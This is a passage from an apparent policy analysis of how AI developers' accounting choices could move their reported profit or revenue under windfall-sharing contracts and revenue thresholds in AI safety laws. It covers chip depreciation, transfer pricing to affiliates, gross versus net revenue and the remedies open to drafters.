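Leaks in the definition could also make the clause less useful for safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model a race in which each firm can move faster by taking less care, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. The probability that the winner avoids disaster, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, and on how much firms dislike losing, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival winning and 1 if they think it as bad as a disaster. With no clause, and a lead smaller than *e*:

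*s* = *Δ* / *e*

If the winner must donate a share *τ* of the prize, losing matters less, because part of the money goes to good causes whoever wins. The firms then behave as if *e* were smaller, by a factor of

*λ* = (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

where *d* measures how much firms dislike the donations, on the same scale as *e*. Take a lead of 0.2, *e* of 0.8 and *d* of 0.2. Without a clause, the winner avoids disaster 25% of the time. If it must donate half the prize, *λ* is about 0.56 and the figure rises to 45%. But if every firm expects the winner to hide half of its profit, the donation is in effect a quarter of the prize, and the figure is only 32%. The inputs here are invented and the model is very simple, so the percentages mean little in themselves. The direction seems right, though: the clause can only calm a race if the firms in it believe that the winner will report its profit honestly.

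### Lowering profit inside one firm

Changing an accounting estimate costs far less per dollar of profit moved than selling invoices at a discount, as the British company did. A firm might therefore change an estimate even when its profit is well above a threshold. The main limit is that its auditors have to accept the estimate.

For an AI developer the largest estimate is often the life of its chips. Suppose Firm A's chips actually work for six years and the firm buys no more of them, and that a benefit-sharing scheme takes 10% of any annual profit above $4.5bn. In billions of dollars:

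| Assumed chip life | Yearly charge while it lasts | Profit in each of years 1–3 | Profit in each of years 4–5 | Profit in year 6 | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.65 |
| 5 years | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 6 years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.30 |

Total profit is $30bn in every row. The three-year life postpones the payments but makes them more than five times as large as under the six-year life, because it concentrates profit in the later years. A firm that picked the shortest life it could defend would pay more under this scheme, unless the scheme expired after year three.

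It would do much better if it kept growing. Suppose a developer buys $10bn of chips in its first year and doubles its purchases every year. In the fourth year, depreciating the chips over three years produces a charge of about $47bn, while depreciating them over five years produces a charge of $30bn, a difference of $17bn. In the fifth year the difference is $31bn. The postponed profit from old chips arrives, but larger charges on new chips outweigh it for as long as purchases keep growing quickly.

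A firm that rents its computing has no chips to depreciate, but it can choose how long to rent for. Anthropic's filing says that short-term computing costs significantly more, without giving the premium. If the premium was about 13%, the same $5.0bn of computing would have cost about $570m less under long contracts, enough to eliminate the operating loss. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to pay extra, since its sales had grown about 47% in a quarter and it needed the capacity. Overpaying an unrelated supplier makes little sense as a way of gaming a trigger, because the firm loses a whole dollar to avoid sharing part of it. That reasoning does not apply when the supplier is an affiliate.

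A firm's profit in a given year depends on when it deducts its research costs. Firm A spent $2bn, $3bn and $6bn on AI development over three years. If it deducts each year's spending at once, its latest profit is $4bn. If it treats the spending as an investment and spreads each year's amount over three years, it deducts $3.7bn in the latest year instead of $6bn, and its profit is $6.3bn. American accounting rules generally require firms to deduct research at once, while international rules require them to spread some development costs once a product looks likely to succeed. One of two identical developers could therefore exceed a $5bn profit threshold while the other stayed below it, because they follow different accounting rules, even if neither was trying to avoid the threshold.

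Firms have more freedom with provisions, which are charges for costs they expect but have not yet paid. If Firm A expects to lose some copyright lawsuits and sets aside $3bn, this year's profit falls to $1bn. If it settles two years later for $1bn, the unused $2bn goes back into profit. To smooth profit, a manager could set aside too much in good years and release the excess in bad ones. Under the Windfall Clause, this would keep more of the profit in the lower brackets. Auditors can check an estimate for ordinary lawsuits against past cases, but they would find it harder to judge a provision for harm that a model might do, since, according to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

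Stock pay lowers profit without using any cash, and its size depends on when it is measured. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of stock options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100m. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3bn. They use this example to argue that directors may lawfully promise something that costs little at the time but becomes enormous later. Company accounts generally record the estimated value of options as an expense when the firm grants them, while US tax law usually lets the firm deduct the employee's gain when the employee exercises them. A measure based on taxable profit could therefore fall by billions just when a company has become very successful.

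Drafters could exclude stock pay from costs when calculating profit, as Anthropic's adjusted figures do. A firm could then lower its measured profit by paying staff in cash instead, since cash pay would still count as a cost.

Donations are harder to handle. Anthropic's $2.0bn of donation-matching charges lowered its operating profit, so under a contract based on that measure, giving to charity would reduce what the firm had to share. That may be fair if the money goes where the contract would have sent it, but less so if it goes to a foundation that the firm's founders direct. A contract could calculate profit before donations, then deduct only gifts to approved recipients from the payment the firm owes.

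A firm can also move a cost from one line of the accounts to another. Suppose Firm A borrows $40bn at 8% to buy back shares from its owners. The interest of $3.2bn a year leaves its operating profit at $4bn but cuts its profit before tax to $0.8bn. Measured by net profit, the firm would look poorer, even though its models and customers are the same and its owners have received $40bn. A trigger based on operating profit would be unaffected.

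Companies that want to sell shares usually want to look profitable. OpenAI disappointed shareholders when it told investors that its operating loss had widened to $12.3bn in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $6.7bn, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. This pressure should discourage a firm from understating its profit just to avoid a benefit-sharing payment.

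A firm's wish to show investors a high profit is weaker protection than it looks, because investors consider more than one measure of profit. Anthropic disclosed an operating loss and an adjusted margin of 15% in the same document, though no source suggests that it chose its charges with any obligation in mind. But a firm that owed a share of its operating profit could deduct every available charge from that profit and still direct shareholders to the adjusted figure. The contract could instead base the share on whatever adjusted measure the firm gives investors. The firm would then have to report worse results to its shareholders in order to pay less, at least until it changed how it calculated the measure.

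### Reinvestment

Firm A can also get rid of its $4bn profit by spending it on the business. If it spends the money on researchers and experiments, it deducts the full amount at once and reports no profit. If it buys chips, it spreads their cost over five years, so $4bn of chips adds only $0.8bn to this year's costs, and the firm would have to buy $20bn of them to bring its profit to zero. Under a tax code that allows immediate deduction, $4bn of chips would be enough.

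Unlike a change in assumed chip life, reinvestment uses up the money. Most people would also expect a growing technology firm to reinvest, so a regulator would find it very hard to tell whether a firm was doing so to avoid a duty or because it had good projects, and many firms would be doing it for both reasons.

Whether the public loses from reinvestment depends partly on what the investment earns. Suppose a scheme takes 10% of Firm A's profit. If the firm reports its $4bn now, outsiders receive $0.4bn. If it reinvests the $4bn at a return of 20% a year and reports the proceeds after five years, it reports about $10bn and outsiders receive about $1bn. They would do better to wait, unless they could earn more than 20% a year on the money themselves or needed it sooner, as people who had lost their jobs to AI might.

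That assumes the five years end. A firm that reinvests its profit every year never reaches the payment date. Its shareholders can still get money in the meantime by selling shares, which become more valuable as the firm grows, but the scheme's intended beneficiaries hold nothing they can sell.

Developers' spending plans suggest that the wait could be long. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4bn, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that about $447.5bn of this falls before 2031, or roughly $105bn a year, which is more than the company's current annualised revenue. The commitments are not suspicious. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which would raise profit if sales keep up. But a developer with commitments on this scale could have several times Anthropic's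 present revenue and still report little profit for years.

Reinvestment is even worse when it postpones safety duties, because the money buys the capability those duties exist to control. The amendment in which Anthropic reported its third-quarter operating loss also contained a new warning about its models. Rijo reports that the company said it "may imminently meet" a definition in its safety framework, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz reads the original filing as setting out a business plan based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A law that began to regulate developers once they made an operating profit would not have covered Anthropic in the quarter before it published that warning.

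None of the safety laws and bills described earlier uses profit as its measure, and that is the right choice. Bova and colleagues assume that a firm cannot earn windfall profits without risking a disaster, which may well be true. But a firm that keeps reinvesting can run that risk for years before it has any windfall to share.

For benefit-sharing, drafters could bar firms from deducting development spending. Firm A's measured profit would then be $10bn, and it could not lower it by hiring more researchers. At a 10% rate it would owe $1bn, a quarter of its actual profit. A firm that spent more on development than it earned would owe money while making a loss, and might have to borrow to pay. Smaller developers would find that hardest, so the rule would need a high threshold.

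A gentler version would let the firm deduct its reinvestment but record the postponed payment as a debt with interest. If Firm A reinvests its $4bn, it postpones a payment of $0.4bn, which at 8% a year grows to $0.59bn after five years. The firm would gain from delay only if its projects earned more than 8% a year, in which case it should probably invest in them anyway. The scheme would still lose the money if the firm failed before it paid.

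The debt also needs a due date. It could fall due when the firm pays a dividend or buys back shares, because the owners are then taking money out and can hardly say that the business needs all of it. But owners could still profit by selling their shares to other investors, which would not make the debt fall due because it takes no money out of the firm.

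## Profit: transfer pricing between affiliates

A transfer price is the price that one affiliate charges another for goods, services, loans or rights. Overpaying a supplier costs a firm's owners nothing if they also own the supplier, so a group that could set these prices freely could decide which of its companies made the profit.

### The arm's-length rule

Since 1928, US law has let the government move reported income between businesses under common control to prevent tax evasion or to show clearly what each business earned. The usual test is the arm's-length rule, which requires affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge in the same circumstances.

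The rule is easy to apply when unrelated companies trade the same thing. If independent cloud companies rent out a chip for $3 an hour and Firm A's subsidiary charges Firm A $9 for an identical one, a tax inspector can point to the difference. Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, have no market price. Developers usually either publish their weights or keep them private, and they have little reason to sell their best model's weights to an unrelated company. The same is true of their training algorithms. Without a comparable sale, the inspector has to estimate what the rights will earn, usually from the firm's own forecasts.

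When an affiliate supplies training data, it may be unclear what it is selling. Mayer Brown's *AI Training Data And Transfer Pricing* (2026) considers a US company that trains a model on user data belonging to its European subsidiary. The subsidiary might be selling a copy, licensing a trade secret or providing a service. The answer could depend on whether the parent downloads the data or trains the model on the subsidiary's servers, and European privacy law may require the latter anyway. The value is also uncertain, because training does not use data up, which suggests a low price, but it changes the model, which suggests a higher one. The law firm expects many taxpayers to call such a deal a service. The label matters because US rules on repricing a deal after the event cover rights but not services.

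### How the profit moves

Suppose Firm A's home company sells the rights to a new model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country before the model has any customers. The model succeeds, and the subsidiary licenses the rights back to the home company for $3bn a year. In billions of dollars:

| | Home company's profit | Subsidiary's profit | Consolidated profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fee | 4 | 0 | 4 |
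| With the fee | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The group gains from this only if the subsidiary bought the rights cheaply, since a high price would have given the home company a large profit on the sale. If the fees last five years and the buyer discounts future money at 17.7% a year, they are worth $9.4bn at the time of the sale. But nobody yet knows whether the model will succeed. If it has a one in five chance of success and is otherwise worthless, a fair price is $1.9bn. The price would be $0.9bn at one in ten and $4.7bn at one in two. Before the launch, an inspector would struggle to rule out any of these prices, and the firm's engineers know far more about the odds than the inspector does.

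Suppose a benefit-sharing scheme takes 10% of profit above $2bn. If the scheme uses the home company's accounts, the fee cuts the payment from $200m to nothing. Consolidated accounts leave out payments within the group, so under them the firm owes $200m with or without the fee. A test that adds up the group's profit within one country fails in the same way as a single-company test, because the subsidiary is abroad.

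But if Firm A's founders own the low-tax company directly, Firm A does not control it, and Firm A's consolidated profit also falls to $1bn. A benefit-sharing contract therefore has to include affiliates with the same owners, regardless of how the law defines control.

A firm may have already made this move for tax reasons. If the home country taxes profit at 21% and the low-tax country at 5%, the $3bn fee saves $480m a year. A trigger based on a single company's profit would then miss the $3bn at no extra cost to the firm, and a regulator would find it very hard to show that the firm's purpose was to escape the trigger.

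### What Facebook's foreign rights were worth

Facebook, now called Meta, used a different arrangement called cost-sharing, in which affiliates split the cost of future development and each owns the results in its own territory. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the American parent and an Irish subsidiary agreed in September 2010 to develop the next versions of Facebook's technology together. The parent kept the rights in the United States and Canada, and the Irish company received the rights everywhere else.

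In return, the Irish company had to pay a share of each year's development costs, in proportion to the benefit it expected. It also had to pay for Facebook's existing technology, brand, and relationships with users and advertisers in its territory. These payments went to the parent, whereas Firm A's licence fee goes to the subsidiary. Profit can still leave the home country under cost-sharing, because the subsidiary keeps the foreign earnings, and the less it pays for the existing assets, the more profit it keeps.

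Facebook valued those assets at $6.3bn. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued them at $13.88bn in 2016 and $19.95bn at trial, according to EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method is valid* (2025).

The IRS's method starts with what the Irish company could expect to earn under the agreement. It then subtracts what the company could have expected if it had merely licensed the technology and sold advertising. The difference is the price of the rights. The court accepted this method but found that the IRS had applied it unreasonably. The dispute was mainly about three inputs: the revenue forecast, the discount rate and a fair return for selling advertisements. With the court's inputs, including the 17.7% discount rate in Facebook's own documents, the estimate was $7.786bn. That is 24% above Facebook's figure and 61% below the one the IRS defended at trial.

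Facebook's main valuation expert lowered his estimate from $8.6bn in his first report to $8.0bn in his second and $5.9bn at trial. The U.S. Tax Court wrote of the three main valuation experts, two of them Facebook's, that "we have used a large shaker of salt to compensate for their advocacy". These experts were valuing a business with existing sales and a detailed long-range plan. Experts would have much more room to disagree about the value of the rights to an untested AI model.

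A group can also reduce the yearly payments by leaving costs out of the shared pool. Suppose Firm A's home company spends $6bn on development, including $2bn in stock pay, and an affiliate has agreed to bear half. The affiliate owes $3bn if the pool includes stock pay and $2bn if it doesn't, so leaving it out lowers the home company's profit by $1bn. *Meta Must Share Option Costs Post-Altera, IRS Says* (Moses, 2026) reports that the IRS argues Meta's income for 2017 and 2018 should rise by roughly $3bn because companies must share the cost of employee stock options. AI developers pay their staff heavily in stock, so this choice could matter a great deal to them.

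The 2010 dispute is not over. In October 2025, Meta and the IRS each accused the other of misreading the ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025). Meta (2026) said in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that the court had not yet entered a decision, and that either side could appeal once it did.

### Repricing after the profits arrive

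Congress foresaw that a company might transfer rights early, for a low royalty, and later say that nobody could have predicted the rights would succeed. In 1986 it required the income from such a transfer to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Revives Commensurate-With-Income Standard in Transfer Pricing* (2026) explains that this lets the IRS adjust the price in later years based on what the rights actually earned.

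The IRS rarely used the power. In a 2007 memo, its lawyers treated later profits as evidence of what the company should have forecast, but allowed the company to rebut that evidence. A January 2025 memo removed the chance to rebut, so actual profits are decisive even if nobody could have foreseen them.

Firm A sold its rights for $1.9bn when they had a one-in-five chance of earning $3bn a year, so its forecast averaged $0.6bn a year. Under the 2007 memo, it could defend the price by showing that this forecast was reasonable at the time, but under the 2025 memo only the $3bn would count.

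The regulations contain exceptions. Bettge, Gerling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dreaming of Infallibility* that the IRS cannot reprice most licences if total profits so far are between 80% and 120% of the forecast and the company meets several other conditions, such as having a written agreement and a proper price at the start. After five such years in a row, the protection becomes permanent. Profits outside the range are excusable if they came from extraordinary events that the company could neither control nor reasonably anticipate. Firm A's profits are five times its forecast, and it would struggle to argue that the success of its own product was an extraordinary event.

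In September 2025 the IRS used the power against Meta over the same transfer to Ireland, demanding another $15.89bn in tax for 2017 to 2019. Most of that probably comes from repricing, which added over $54bn to Meta's income, according to Bloomberg Tax. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) reports Meta's argument that the court's May 2025 ruling had already settled the issue. The IRS replies that Meta's objections to the regulations repeat arguments that an appeals court has rejected, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*. In *Facebook Decision Enables IRS To Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025), Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain suggest that the May ruling, which many people saw as a win for Meta, could leave it worse off because it opened the way to this larger claim.

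Repricing with hindsight corrects for the firm's better knowledge of its own prospects, but it can also penalise firms that priced honestly. Suppose a subsidiary buys the rights to five untested models at the fair price of $1.9bn each, and one succeeds. It has paid about $9.4bn in total for rights worth $9.4bn. If the tax authority then reprices only the successful model, the subsidiary pays about $17bn for the same rights. The statute could in principle also lower the price of the four failures, but Bloomberg Tax expects the IRS to resist companies that try to make such adjustments themselves. Bettge and colleagues also object that the regulation for sales and licences gives no method for calculating the new price.

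Other countries may not accept the result either. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments use to settle disputes under tax treaties, lets a company rebut evidence based on later profits. If the United States reprices a transfer and the other country refuses to accept the new price, both may tax the same profit.

For benefit-sharing, the main drawback of repricing is delay. The IRS sent its demand 15 years after the transfer and six years after the last tax year it covered. People who lose their jobs to AI could not wait that long for support. Repricing also corrects only taxable profit, so a contract based on a subsidiary's published accounts would need its own repricing clause.

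### Where windfalls end up

The economists Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimate that multinationals book around 36% of their foreign profits in tax havens, a figure cited in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2026). Some of that profit comes from real business in those countries, and an average cannot show what happens when a firm suddenly earns much more.

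Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler studied that question in oil, gas and mining. They matched production records to the reports that large multinationals file on their profits, staff and assets in each country. Their sample covers 77 groups in 206 countries from 2016 to 2023, with average yearly profits of $4.4bn, close to Firm A's.

The researchers tested this with commodity prices, because when copper rises and gold does not, a copper producer gets a windfall that a gold producer misses. Within each group, they also compared affiliates in havens with affiliates in non-haven countries where the group extracted nothing. When prices rose by 10%, profits at the haven affiliates grew by about 5.5 percentage points more than at the others.

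About 21 cents of each extra dollar of group profit went to havens, compared with an average of 12 cents. The 21-cent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 to 39 cents. The havens include Switzerland and Singapore, where commodity traders might earn more in a boom even if no one shifted profit. But the extra profit was concentrated in affiliates that lend money within their own group, which fits profit shifting better than higher trading income. Haven affiliates also showed no sign of taking on more losses when prices fell.

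The share in havens rose by about one percentage point for every 10% increase in group profit. Standard models of profit shifting do not predict this. They assume that shifting gets harder as the amount grows relative to a firm's real activity, so when a price boom raises profit but not activity, the amount shifted stays the same and its share falls. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler let the cost of shifting an amount *s* depend on total profit *π* as well:

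*C* = (*γ* / 2) × *s*² / *π*^*β*

Here *γ* measures how hard shifting is. A firm shifts profit until the tax saved on one more dollar, *Δτ*, equals the extra cost, which gives a haven share of

*s* / *π* = (*Δτ* / *γ*) × *π*^(*β* − 1)

The haven share falls as profit grows if *β* is below 1 and rises if *β* is above 1. They estimate *β* at about 1.85. If that held for large changes, doubling a firm's profit would multiply its haven share by 2^0.85, or about 1.8, raising it from 12% to about 21%.

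If a better model let an AI developer raise prices, its profit could also jump without much change in its staff or buildings. Unlike an oil field, the developer's rights to the model can be moved to an affiliate in another country. AI developers might therefore shift even more of a windfall to affiliates than commodity producers do, although the evidence so far comes from mines and wells.

European windfall taxes suggest how much revenue profit shifting might cost. France expected its 2022 levy on energy companies to raise about €200m but collected €69m, according to Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues (2026), in *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens*. Profit shifting may explain only part of that shortfall, since revenue forecasts go wrong for many reasons. Spain based its levy on turnover, which is harder to shift, and raised about €1.1bn, but a turnover levy also charges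 companies that make no profit.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Several technology companies have invested in AI developers that then buy their chips or computing. Tax specialists warn that authorities might treat the investor and the developer as related because they depend on each other so heavily, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026). If authorities did, the arm's-length rule would apply to the price of the computing.

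Consolidated accounts would not correct for an inflated price charged by a minority investor, because the investor is outside the developer's group. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of Firm A and overcharges it by $1bn. Firm A's consolidated profit falls from $4bn to $3bn. Before tax, the cloud company gains $1bn in sales and loses $0.3bn through its stake, so it is $0.7bn better off at the expense of Firm A's other owners.

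Those owners have a strong incentive to object, which probably protects a benefit-sharing scheme better than the tax rules do. The protection weakens if the investor compensates them, for example by paying a generous price for new shares. The price of computing can at least be compared with market prices, though a contract for an entire data centre may have few close equivalents.

### Counting the group as one firm

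Chiocchetti and colleagues recommend calculating windfall profit for the whole group and then dividing it between countries by a formula. Applied to all company profit, this is unitary taxation. Suppose Firm A makes half its sales and has 80% of its payroll at home, with the rest in other large countries. The low-tax subsidiary has neither customers nor staff. In billions of dollars, the taxable profit is:

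| Method | Home country | Other large countries | Low-tax country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, after the licence fee | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Formula based on sales | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Formula based on payroll | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The licence fee makes no difference under either formula, and nobody has to decide what the model weights were worth in the year of the sale. Firm A would have to move real customers or staff to reduce its taxable profit at home. Chiocchetti and colleagues consider sales the more robust basis, because a firm can move its production more easily than it can move its customers.

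The main difficulty is getting governments to agree on a formula. If the home country uses payroll and the others use sales, they will together tax $5.2bn, which is more than the actual profit of $4bn. If the home country uses sales and the others use payroll, they will tax only $2.8bn. Each government has a reason to prefer the formula that gives it more to tax. A country that is home to most AI researchers but only half the customers would lose heavily from a sales formula, and it could reasonably argue that the research created the profit.

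Estimates of who would gain from unitary taxation are also uncertain. *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world* (Schultz, 2026) uses OECD data to model its effects for the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns on tax avoidance. The main sample covers between 34% and 76% of global multinational profit. The data also record sales by the seller's location, so Schultz has to estimate where the customers are. A tax authority would face the same problem with an online AI service, especially if the developer sells it through another company.

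Chiocchetti and colleagues also suggest taxing the rise in a company's market value, which doesn't depend on where the group books its profit. Such a tax would cover an AI developer whose value rises sharply while it reports losses, but a firm could also owe tax on gains that disappear the following year.

Even a perfect formula would not stop firms from using their choices about chip lives, provisions and reinvestment to change the group's total profit. But a voluntary benefit-sharing contract can avoid most of the political difficulty, because no governments are dividing the money between them and the contract needs only the consolidated total. A country acting alone could use consolidated profit to decide whether a firm owes anything, and the country's share of the firm's worldwide sales to decide how much. At a 10% rate, Firm A would owe its home country 10% of half its $4bn profit, or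 $200m, whatever its subsidiary charged for the model.

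## Revenue: what counts as a sale, and whose sale it is

Revenue does not depend on a firm's costs, so most methods of lowering profit don't change it. Firm A can shorten the assumed life of its chips, hire more researchers or overpay an affiliate for a licence, and its revenue stays at $20bn. To lower its revenue, it has to sell less or arrange for some of its sales not to count.

### California's test

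The $500m threshold in SB 53 applies to the gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. All sales count, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to include its grocery sales.

The statute's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, cover "model weight" and "property" but not "gross revenues". That leaves some doubt about whether sales within a group count. Suppose a developer and its affiliates sell $300m of services to customers, and one affiliate pays another $250m for a licence. Consolidated accounts show revenue of $300m, but adding up each company's own revenue gives $550m. Using the consolidated figure makes more sense, since the licence fee brings the group no money.

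An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100m. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the increase to $500m among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The changes also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m.

Frontier developers with revenue below $500m must publish a report when they release a model, but it only has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A developer with revenue of $499m can therefore release a frontier model without publishing any assessment of its catastrophic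 risks.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, arguing that small companies can build risky models too. Their letter cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and quoted the state's own expert working group, which had called thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable", partly because they could cover big companies in other industries that were only exploring AI.

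Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post, estimates that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500m in 2024. Any of them would become a large frontier developer by training a model above 10²⁶ operations, while a startup below that sales threshold would not, even if it trained an identical model. Few are likely to be affected, because according to the post nearly all of them will probably license a model from someone else. The post's other objection, that a model is no safer when a company with low sales trains it, is harder to answer.

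A federal discussion draft uses the same $500m threshold but would impose more on developers above it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would need outside audits and could face fines of up to $1m a day. In the earlier example, duties costing $5m gave a developer with revenue between $500m and $525m a reason to turn customers away. If audits raised the cost to $20m, that range would extend to $600m.

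### Gross or net

Firm A can report revenue of $20bn gross, treating the $2bn that its cloud partner keeps as a cost, or $18bn net.

Under accounting rules, whose sale it is depends on which company is the principal, meaning the one that provides the service, and which is an agent that only arranges the sale. The principal is usually the company that controls the service before the customer gets it. Signs of control include setting the price and having to put things right when the service fails, but these signs can conflict. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

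OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells its models, so it records the full price as revenue and lists the cloud company's share under sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and records only its own share as revenue. Semafor puts that share at 20 cents on the dollar. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

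The choice between gross and net reporting matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Semafor reports that gross reporting would add up to $8bn to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which The Decoder put at around $25bn. Anthropic's figure would fall by only about 6 to 10% if it switched to net, according to Axios. On annualised revenue of $65bn, that is a drop of $3.9bn to $6.5bn.

Both companies' revenue is far above $500m under either method, and they are under pressure to report more. In an internal memo described in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of using its deals with Amazon and Google to inflate its headline revenue. A safety regulator has little reason to object if a developer overstates its revenue.

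A smaller developer might prefer the lower figure. Suppose its customers pay $600m a year, all through cloud companies that keep 20%. Its revenue is $600m gross and $480m net. It could switch from gross to net by rewriting its contracts so that the cloud companies set the prices and handle customers' complaints. Its profit would stay the same and it would pay little beyond lawyers' fees, though it would lose some control over its customers. If it kept only 20 cents on the dollar, as OpenAI does on Azure, customers could spend $2.5bn a year on its models before its net revenue reached $500m.

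SB 53's word "gross" may prevent this, if a court takes it to mean everything customers pay. But it could also mean the revenue line in the company's accounts, before costs, which would already be net. A clearer statute would count whatever final customers pay for access to the developer's models, whoever sells it. The regulator could then ask the cloud companies for the same figure and compare the two.

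That rule would be harder to defend for developers that give their weights away. Sacra notes that American companies such as Fireworks sell access to Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Counting what customers pay those companies as Moonshot's revenue would better reflect how widely people use the model, but it could put Moonshot above a threshold because of sales it neither made nor controlled.

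### Timing, credits and customers who invest

A developer generally records revenue when it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a customer pays $120m on 1 October for a year's access, only $30m counts in that calendar year. If the developer instead sells a copy of the model, it may be able to record the whole price on delivery. A three-year deal worth $300m could therefore add $300m to the first year's revenue if it is a sale of a copy, or $100m to each of the three years if it is a sale of access. A developer with $350m in other sales would then report first-year revenue of $650m or $450m.

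Delay alone cannot keep a developer below the threshold for long. Suppose its sales are steady at $510m a year. It has to postpone $10m in the first year to report $500m. That $10m carries over into the second year, so the developer has to postpone $20m that year and $30m in the third. If its sales are growing, the postponed amounts rise faster.

Many AI sales also leave developers little revenue to postpone. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that customers' usage affects when the company records contracted revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8bn of contracted revenue still to record, less than it had earned in the previous three months. A developer that charges this way could delay revenue only by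 getting its customers to use less in December.

Accounts generally subtract from revenue whatever a seller gives back to a customer, including credits, rebates and shares. A developer that charges $540m and gives its customers $50m in shares would report $490m in revenue. It would keep all the cash, but its existing owners would lose $50m because their stake shrinks. This is an expensive way to stay under a revenue threshold, since turning away $50m of sales would cost the owners only $10m in lost profit.

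Reducing revenue costs a developer much less if the customer returns the value in another form. Suppose one of the developer's investors also pays it $50m a year to use its models. They could agree that the investor will use the models for free and overpay by $50m for its next batch of shares. The developer would receive the same cash, but its revenue would fall from $540m to $490m. An auditor who saw both contracts should treat them as one deal and add the $50m back to revenue. But the auditor would first have to decide what the shares were worth, which can be hard when valuations change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $380bn in February 2026 and $965bn in May.

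A developer could lower its reported revenue by bartering with a supplier that is also a customer. Suppose it buys $400m of computing from a cloud company and sells that company $100m of model access. It could instead provide the access free and pay $300m for the computing. Its reported revenue would fall by $100m and its profit would not change. Accounting rules generally treat payment in kind as revenue, but an auditor could easily miss a discount inside a large computing contract.

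Relationships of this kind are common among the largest developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon held a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $74bn on paper, that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and that Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its own customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft a total of at least $269bn for computing, and that all three resell its models. Neither report suggests that the companies used their deals to lower Anthropic's revenue.

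A young developer may also depend on very few buyers. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers. If a developer with revenue of $510m depended as heavily on two customers, renegotiating one contract could bring it below the threshold.

### How well firms hide revenue

Every sale has a buyer, and a business buyer normally records the payment so that it can deduct the amount from its taxable profit. Costs such as provisions have no second party to record them. Even a private company appears in other companies' records. capefearadvisors found that 999 filings in the US securities regulator's database named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, when Anthropic had published none of its own.

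Pakistan's corporate tax allows a comparison of the two measures. Companies owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover (revenue), whichever was larger. The two amounts are equal when profit is about 1.43% of turnover. Above that point, a company could save 35 rupees in tax by inventing 100 rupees of costs. Below it, the company paid tax on turnover, so inventing costs saved nothing.

Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, found that companies' reported profits bunched at the point where the tax switched between profit and turnover. A turnover tax of 0.5% hardly changes how much it makes sense for a company to produce, so they concluded that most of these companies had stopped exaggerating their costs once doing so no longer lowered their tax. They estimate that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70%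 of corporate income. In their model of the whole tax, switching from profit to turnover raises 74% more money without reducing companies' total profits.

The low rate probably helped, because hiding 100 rupees of sales saved a company only half a rupee in turnover tax. By contrast, a developer with revenue just above $500m could avoid millions of dollars in duties by hiding a small part of that revenue.

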